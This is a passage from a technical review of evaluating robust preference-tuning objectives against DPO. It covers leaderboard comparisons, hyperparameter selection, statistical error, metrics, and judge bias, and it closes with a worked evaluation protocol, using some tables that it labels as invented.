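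With HH-RLHF removed, the robust objective scores 1.0 or 2.4 points higher on HHH-Alignment, depending on which of two ordinary runs it is compared with. On MT-Bench, it scores 0.8 points higher than one ordinary run and 1.4 points lower than the other. The two ordinary runs come from separate comparisons with total variation and chi-squared objectives, but neither uses an ambiguity set. Their MT-Bench scores still differ by 2.2 points, more than the robust objective gains on that test set in any of these comparisons.

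Leaving out HH-RLHF also raised the ordinary model's RewardBench score by 1.3 to 1.9 points. For this collection, the choice of sources may matter as much as the objective.

### Leaderboard results and the DPO baseline

The largest reported gains on outside tests come from KLDPO on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Xu and colleagues had Llama models write ten responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt, scored the responses with ArmoRM, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a preference pair. They trained the models on these pairs with DPO and KLDPO, and also trained the two smaller models with WDPO.

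The leaderboard's six tests cover different abilities. IFEval checks whether an answer follows precise instructions, such as a minimum number of words. MATH contains difficult competition problems, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MuSR requires reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries. BBH is a mixture of reasoning puzzles, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

With Llama 3.1 8B, KLDPO raised the IFEval score from 62 to 75 and the MATH score from 3 to 22. Jian and Yang later ran the same tests on the same base model, and their ordinary DPO policy did about as well as KLDPO had:

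| Llama 3.1 8B policy | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, DPO | 62 | 50 | 3 | 29 | 44 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Xu and colleagues, KLDPO, $\tau = 0.01$ | 75 | 51 | 22 | 31 | 36 | 37 | 42.0 |
| Jian and Yang, DPO | 75.4 | 51.1 | 19.5 | 30.0 | 38.0 | 36.8 | 41.8 |
| Jian and Yang, TPO, label radius 0.005 | 79.6 | 51.7 | 20.7 | 30.8 | 38.0 | 37.1 | 43.0 |

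KLDPO's average score is 5.2 points above DPO's in its own paper but only 0.2 points above it in the other paper. Most of the 5.2-point gap may therefore come from a DPO baseline that lost abilities during tuning.

KLDPO's large gains are on IFEval and MATH, which supports this explanation. Both tests require the model to write an answer, so a policy that had started to write rambling or badly formatted answers would fail them even if its knowledge of the material were intact. More training with DPO also lowered the IFEval score, from 62 after two passes through the data to 53 after four. The leaderboard scores BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro by comparing the probabilities of fixed answer options instead, and on MuSR, KLDPO scored 8 points lower than DPO.

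Both studies used responses written by the policy and labels from ArmoRM, but their recipes differ in other ways:

| Setting | Xu and colleagues | Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
| $\beta$ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.000005 |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 |
| Passes through the data | 2 in the main text, 8 in the appendix | 1 |

The value of $\beta$ may matter most. To reach a margin of 2, a policy must change the log-odds between two responses by 20 if $\beta$ is 0.1 and by 200 if it is 0.01, so a policy trained with the smaller value tends to move much further from the reference model. But the lower learning rate has the opposite effect, and nobody has changed these settings one at a time, so the cause of the weak baseline is uncertain.

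KLDPO may have avoided the damage by learning less from most of its data. At a temperature of 0.01, a pair whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times as much weight, so each update depends mainly on a few pairs in the batch. This could keep the policy from fitting the rest as closely. If so, a larger $\beta$ or less training might help ordinary DPO just as much. Scores for the untuned Llama models would show whether KLDPO improved their abilities or only preserved them, but neither paper reports those scores.

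The two papers report similar DPO baselines for Llama 3.2 1B, with IFEval scores of 48 and 51.3 and MATH scores of about 8. For the 3B model, however, DPO scores 8 on MATH in one paper and 21.4 in the other. Like this gap, KLDPO's gain on MATH is absent with the 1B model and appears with the larger ones, at 11 points for the 3B model and 19 for the 8B model.

WDPO's results are more modest. With the 1B model and its stronger setting, it beats DPO on 21 of the 39 sub-tasks, trails on 15 and ties on three. With the 3B model, it gains 7 points on IFEval but loses 2 on MATH.

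### Robust methods under one recipe

TPO's gains are small but are measured against a stronger baseline. With the 8B model, it improves IFEval by 4.2 points at its best label radius and changes the other five scores by at most 1.2. With the 3B model, it gains up to 4.1 points on IFEval and loses between 0.3 and 1.3 on MATH. The best radius varies by model and test, and choosing it from these scores overstates the improvement a developer should expect on new data.

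Some of TPO's improvement doesn't come from protection against changed labels. With the label radius set to zero, the 8B model still gains 2.2 points on IFEval and scores slightly higher on MATH than at a radius of 0.005. The remaining protections reweight UltraFeedback's categories and perturb the prompt embeddings.

Jian and Yang also trained several methods on Llama 3.2 1B with the same data, starting model and training schedule, which avoids the problem of different baselines:

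| Method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.3 | 35.6 | 8.1 | 23.2 | 31.6 | 20.0 | 28.3 |
| WDPO | 47.9 | 36.1 | 8.0 | 24.1 | 32.5 | 19.4 | 28.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 52.1 | 36.4 | 8.6 | 24.3 | 32.6 | 19.7 | 29.0 |
| TPO | 53.0 | 35.9 | 8.3 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 20.5 | 28.8 |

All four averages are within a point of each other. WDPO scores 3.4 points below DPO on IFEval here, whereas Xu and colleagues found it 1 to 4 points above DPO with the same base model. Dr. DPO has the best average, although it came last with this model in the Emotion test, where the labels contained no mistakes. ArmoRM's labels on real prompts may contain mistakes, in which case giving high-loss pairs less weight, as Dr. DPO does, would be useful.

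KLDPO is missing from this comparison, so its large gains have yet to be tested against the stronger DPO baseline.

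## How should robustness to preference shift be measured?

In a fair test, researchers choose every method's settings without using data from the target, which is the users or dataset the model will be applied to later. They tune ordinary DPO as carefully as the robust objective and compare the two on the same test examples. They also have the tuned policies' generated answers evaluated by a judge that had no part in labelling the training data. Leaving out any of these steps can change which method appears better.

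### Choosing the radius without the target data

A developer preparing for unknown users can't tune the radius on those users' preferences, yet the best radius varies between tests. With Gemma 2B, the robust DPO of Mandal and colleagues did best at a radius of 0.8 on HHH-Alignment and 0.4 on MT-Bench. Their reward models did best at 0.2 on RewardBench. They report results for every radius, which shows how sensitive the method is to that choice. Quoting only the best result for each test would assume that a developer knew which radius to choose.

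Picking the best radius also turns noise into an apparent gain. Suppose a robust objective has no real effect at any of six radii, and each measured gain has an independent error of 2 points. On average, the best of the six will show a gain of 2.5 points.

A common alternative is to choose the radius using held-out pairs from the training distribution, but this favours the radius that best fits that distribution. Mandal and colleagues' robust DPO was most accurate on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs at a radius of 1.0, where it scored 64.5%. At that radius it also scored 64.5% on HHH-Alignment, almost 5 points below ordinary DPO.

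Researchers studying image classifiers met this problem earlier. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for unfamiliar data. Their test collection, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. They trained models on all but one domain, tested them on the remaining one, and chose settings in three ways. The table gives average accuracy in percent for ordinary training and two of the specialised methods. Group DRO gives more weight to domains with high losses, and invariant risk minimization (IRM) is meant to find features that predict the label the same way in every domain.

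| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from all training domains, pooled | 67.0 | 65.5 | 66.0 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8 | 61.8 | 62.9 |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 68.4 | 69.2 |

IRM scores a point below ordinary training when researchers choose its settings using pooled data, and slightly above it when they use data from the test domain. None of the eight methods beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the researchers chose the settings.

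Validating on a left-out training domain resembles real use more closely than pooled validation does, but it gave worse results here. Most of the difference comes from one artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, in which the relation between colour and label changes across domains. Without Colored MNIST, ordinary training averages 69.5% with pooled validation and 68.7% with left-out domains.

A more recent experiment also found no clear advantage to choosing settings using left-out domains. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tested a rule that shortlists 16 of 64 settings by pooled accuracy, then picks the one with high and consistent accuracy on left-out domains. Zaveri fixed the rule before trying it on two new image datasets with 14 test domains. Compared with pooled validation alone, the rule gained 0.1 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.0.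 It gained 2.7 points on one domain and lost 4.3 on another.

These results concern images, and preference sources may differ from one another in other ways. Leaving out whole sources is still the more direct check on a radius meant for new sources, but developers should also report the setting that pooled validation would have chosen. If the methods rank differently under the two settings, the evidence doesn't show which method is better.

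*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes importance-weighted cross-validation, which gives more weight to validation examples that resemble the target inputs. Developers could use this method if they have unlabelled prompts from the new users. For example, a company whose users shift from software developers to schools could give more weight to prompts like those from schools. The method corrects for the change in prompts only if people's preferences between a given pair of responses stay the same.

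*Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) presents a method for choosing a model for one batch of unlabelled data, assuming that only the frequency of each label has changed. That assumption is of little use for preference pairs, because a dataset builder can change how often the first response wins by swapping the order of the responses. Detecting a change in preferences requires some labels from the new users.

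### Tuning ordinary DPO equally well

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the closest counterpart to DomainBed in preference tuning. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using DPO and 19 variants, five times each. The variants included conservative DPO and a method listed as distributionally robust. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one variant would look significantly different by chance, so Li used a threshold of 0.26%. No variant beat DPO by that standard, including ORPO, which scored 4.1 points higher than DPO.

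The result doesn't establish that the variants are equally good. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs, so a variant with the same spread would have needed to lead by about 6 points for the difference to be significant. Li could easily have missed gains of one or two points, which are typical for robust objectives. All the variants also used the same learning rate, and the test problems were school mathematics like those used in training. A proper counterpart to DomainBed would tune each objective and test it on preference sources left out of training.

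Tuning matters because DPO's settings have large effects. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations were 295 Elo points apart. Elo is a rating scale based on pairwise wins, and this gap means the best policy would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's improvement over the model before preference tuning was smaller, at 176 points, and the worst settings made that model worse.

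A robust objective can outperform a baseline such as DPO simply because its developers tuned it more thoroughly. Copying DPO's settings from another paper doesn't solve this problem, since Mahadik and colleagues found that good settings for one preference dataset didn't reliably carry over to another. Each method should get the same number of tuning trials on the same data.

Held-out DPO loss is also a poor basis for choosing among those trials. Mahadik and colleagues measured the shortfall of each choice on a scale from 0 (the best setting tested) to 1 (the worst). Choosing the setting with the lowest held-out loss gave an average shortfall of 0.62 on chat benchmarks, and for the smallest model it picked the worst setting. The loss depends partly on $\beta$, but its relationship to benchmark performance was still inconsistent when they compared learning rates at a fixed $\beta$. Judging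 a policy's answers is a more direct way to choose.

### Sampling error and variation between runs

A test set is a sample of the comparisons that researchers could have used. If a model has accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

HHH-Alignment has 221 pairs, so a score of 69% has a standard error of 3.1 points and a 95% interval from about 63% to 75%. Scores for individual categories are less certain. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports that the researchers wrote about fifty comparisons per category, which gives a standard error of 6.5 points at the same accuracy.

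Mandal and colleagues report a standard error of 0.1 points for ordinary DPO on this test. This measures variation between training runs, all tested on the same 221 pairs, so it does not show how much the score would change with different test pairs.

Runs with different random seeds may not be independent. Li found that a software fault had made such runs identical, so their standard deviations were zero. After Li fixed the fault, the standard deviation reached 2.0 points for one model.

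Related test pairs add less information than independent ones. MT-Bench has about 3,300 human comparisons but only 80 questions, or about 41 comparisons per question. At an accuracy of 61%, the formula for independent comparisons gives a standard error of 0.8 points. If results on the same question have a correlation of just 0.05, the true standard error is 1.5 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clustered data, and researchers can also estimate the error by repeatedly resampling whole questions. Researchers often ignore these complications, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small.

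### Comparing methods pair by pair

Two models tested on the same pairs tend to find the same ones difficult. A paired test uses this by looking only at pairs where one model is right and the other is wrong. On HHH-Alignment, Mandal and colleagues' ordinary DPO scored 69.2% and their robust version scored 70.6% at its best radius, or about 153 and 156 correct pairs. The division below is invented, but it matches those totals:

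| | Robust DPO right | Robust DPO wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO right | 142 | 11 |
| Ordinary DPO wrong | 14 | 54 |

The models differ on 25 pairs, and robust DPO is right on 14 of them. If neither model were better, a split at least this uneven would happen 69% of the time. A split of 18 to 7, a lead of 5 points, would be significant at the 5% level.

The standard error of the difference is 2.3 points when calculated from the 25 disagreements, compared with 4.4 points if the two scores are treated as independent. Even with the smaller error from pairing, 221 pairs are too few to detect a gain of one or two points.

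Researchers can estimate in advance how many pairs they need. Let $d$ be the share of pairs on which exactly one model is right, and $\delta$ the gain they want to detect. For an 80% chance of finding that gain at the 5% level, the number of independent pairs is about

$$n = \frac{7.8\,d}{\delta^2}.$$

With $d = 0.11$, as in the example, detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 2,200 pairs, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 8,600.

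When policies write answers, random sampling is another source of error, which researchers can reduce by averaging several answers per prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a coding test with 164 questions, where a score of 50% has a standard error of 4 points. Pairing and averaging together can reduce the error of a comparison to 1 or 2 points.

### Five metrics, two rankings

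Even with precise scores, the choice of metric can decide which method wins. Suppose tuned DPO and a robust objective train on the same sources, and the target test has 75% of its pairs from developers and 25% from teachers. All the numbers are invented:

| Measure | Tuned DPO | Robust objective | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 80% | 72% | DPO |
| Target accuracy, developers | 74% | 69% | DPO |
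| Target accuracy, teachers (worst group) | 58% | 65% | Robust |
| Average target accuracy | 70% | 68% | DPO |
| Drop from in-distribution accuracy | 10 points | 4 points | Robust |
| Effective robustness | 0 points | +3.3 points | Robust |
| Gap to a model trained on the target (76%) | 6 points | 8 points | DPO |

Effective robustness is the difference between a model's target accuracy and the accuracy expected from its in-distribution performance. To calculate it, researchers plot both accuracies for a range of ordinary models and fit a trend. In the example, ordinary models keep two-thirds of their lead over guessing, so a model with 72% in-distribution accuracy should score 64.7% on the target. The robust model scores 68%, so its effective robustness is 3.3 percentage points.

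Average accuracy is the best guide if the test has the same mix of groups as the eventual users. A developer who has to serve teachers acceptably has a good reason to choose the robust objective instead, because of its worst-group accuracy. A smaller drop or higher effective robustness is not a good reason by itself. A model that guesses at random has no drop, and the robust model's better figures on both measures come partly from its low in-distribution accuracy. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) makes the same point about image classifiers, where choosing the model with the smallest gap can favour one that is less accurate on both the original and the shifted data.

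Ranking methods by their gap to a model trained on the target gives the same order as ranking them by average accuracy, because each gap is that model's accuracy minus the method's. The gap helps in judging the size of a gain. If DPO trails the target-trained model by 6 points, a gain of 2 points closes a third of the gap. The metrics in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* instead compare a student with its weaker teacher.

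Small groups give noisy scores, so the lowest measured score tends to understate worst-group accuracy. If six groups all have a true accuracy of 70% and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the lowest score will average about 66%. Researchers should therefore define the groups before testing. If they use the results to identify the worst group, they need new pairs to measure its accuracy.

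### Does pairwise accuracy predict a better policy?

Pairwise accuracy is easy to measure, but developers usually want a reward model to help them get better answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well its benchmark predicts performance in two such uses. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several correct answers. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four.

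In best-of-N sampling, a policy generates several responses and a reward model selects one. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests. A reward model's average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses it selected. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that higher benchmark scores were associated with better selections in mathematics and coding.

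The link was much weaker when the reward model was used to train a policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to tune the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good policies, provided they suited the policy being tuned. A gain of one or two benchmark points from a robust objective may therefore not visibly improve the policy after PPO.

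How well the reward model matched the policy's training setup mattered more than its benchmark score. Policies did much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, even if it scored well on the benchmark. They also did worse when the reward model had trained only on Skywork's data but PPO used prompts from another mixture. This suggests that distribution shift can harm a policy in ways that a benchmark score does not reflect, though the two mixtures differ in their responses and labels as well as their prompts.

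Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to test the link. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines 16,038 human preferences from Chatbot Arena with questions that have checkable answers. They had nine reward models label responses from Llama 3.1 8B, used DPO to tune a separate policy on each set of labels, and collected 12,190 votes on the policies in Chatbot Arena.

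Accuracy on the human preferences predicted the policies' ratings better than the other metrics did, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted them better than its average did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weakness during training. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. Four of the nine policies, including the one trained with a 340-billion-parameter reward model, had slightly lower ratings than the untuned policy.

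With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The benchmark's human preferences, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena, so the experiment is evidence that accuracy on the target users' own choices predicts how much they will like a policy, but not that accuracy on one group's choices predicts what another group will like.

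Pairwise accuracy is a reasonable measure for discarding poor reward models and for choosing one for best-of-N sampling. To support a claim that a robust objective produces a better policy, researchers have to train the policy and compare its answers.

### Judges that share the labeller's biases

People rarely judge all of a policy's answers, so researchers usually use a reward model or language model as the judge. A judge that makes random mistakes understates a real improvement. If a policy's answers are better on 60% of prompts and the judge picks the worse answer 20% of the time, the measured win rate is 56%.

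A judge's biases can make a policy seem better when it isn't. Suppose two policies write equally good answers, but the judge picks the longer answer 70% of the time. If one policy's answer is longer on 80% of prompts, its win rate will be $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62\%$. A policy is likely to learn to write longer answers when the judge, or a model with the same bias, labelled its training data. The tests described earlier in which ArmoRM both labelled the pairs and scored the answers have this weakness.

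A second judge is only a partial check. Mahadik and colleagues ranked their DPO settings with a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge. The rank correlations between the two were 0.90 to 0.98 for policies with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but −0.27 for the smallest policy. They note that high agreement doesn't rule out biases shared by both judges. For example, two judges that both prefer long answers can agree on a wrong ranking.

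A better judge is trained on the target users' own labels and is not used to train the policies. Researchers can also compare win rates among answers of similar length, and have people from the target group check a random sample of the judge's choices. They should run this check separately for each policy, because a judge that is usually right may still favour one policy's style.

### A worked protocol

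Suppose researchers want to know whether Mandal and colleagues' total variation objective gives better policies than DPO on a source not used in training. They start with six sources: HH-RLHF, SHP, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer3, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. They remove prompts that appear in more than one source, then train a separate judge on each source's labels, holding out some pairs to check the judge's accuracy.

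The comparison covers four methods: ordinary DPO, conservative DPO, DPO with added supervised training on the preferred responses, and the total variation objective. Conservative DPO and the added supervised training are simple forms of regularisation. Each method is run with 20 combinations of settings, including different learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths.

Each source takes a turn as the target. When the target is Community Alignment, the researchers train on four of the other five sources and test on the fifth, repeating this until each of the five has been left out once. They measure how often the left-out source's judge prefers the policy's answers to the untuned model's. These invented win rates, in percent, are for the best settings at each radius:

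| Radius | HH-RLHF | SHP | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | Chatbot Arena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 62 | 60 | 70 | 66 | 62 | 64.0 |
| 0.1 | 63 | 61 | 70 | 67 | 63 | 64.8 |
| 0.2 | 61 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 62 | 64.4 |
| 0.4 | 58 | 63 | 65 | 64 | 60 | 62.0 |

The researchers choose 0.1, although they would have chosen 0.4 based on SHP alone. They choose the other methods' settings the same way, retrain all four methods on all five sources, and only then test them on Community Alignment.

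The search takes a lot of compute but is feasible. There are 15 ways to leave out two of six sources, and each resulting policy can help choose settings for two targets, so testing four methods with 20 combinations of settings each takes 1,200 runs. Mahadik and colleagues found that the first 20–30% of a run gives useful information about which settings are best, so the researchers can stop most runs early. They should run the leading candidates to the end, because the effect of reweighting may depend on how long training lasts.

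For the final comparison, the target's judge compares each method's answers with those of tuned DPO on the same 2,500 prompts. A win rate near 50% then has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The researchers train each final policy at least three times and decide beforehand what win rate would count as a meaningful gain, such as 52%.

Two controls, based on ideas from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, check the test itself. Two DPO policies trained with different random seeds should each win about half the time. A policy trained on the target source should win clearly, and if it doesn't, the test is unlikely to detect a smaller improvement from a robust objective. People from the target group then compare a sample of the answers without knowing which policy produced them.

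Separate tests change one factor at a time, to find out what the method protects against:

| What changes | How researchers make the change | What they keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Group shares | Draw test pairs from the groups in new proportions | The pairs available within each group |
| Prompts | Leave whole topics out of training | The response models, annotators and instructions |
| Responses | Have a new model answer the same prompts | The prompts, annotators and instructions |
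| Labels | Have a new group judge the same pairs | The prompts, responses and instructions |

Suppose the total variation policy's win rates against tuned DPO on the six targets are 51.5%, 53%, 49%, 52%, 50.5% and 54%. The average is 51.7%, and the method wins on five of the six. Treating the sources as a sample of those a developer might meet gives a 95% interval for the average of 49.8% to 53.5%, so there may be no gain. The interval is probably too narrow, because the six training sets overlap. More prompts from the same sources would make each win rate more precise, but the researchers would need more sources to learn whether the method helps on sources they haven't tested.
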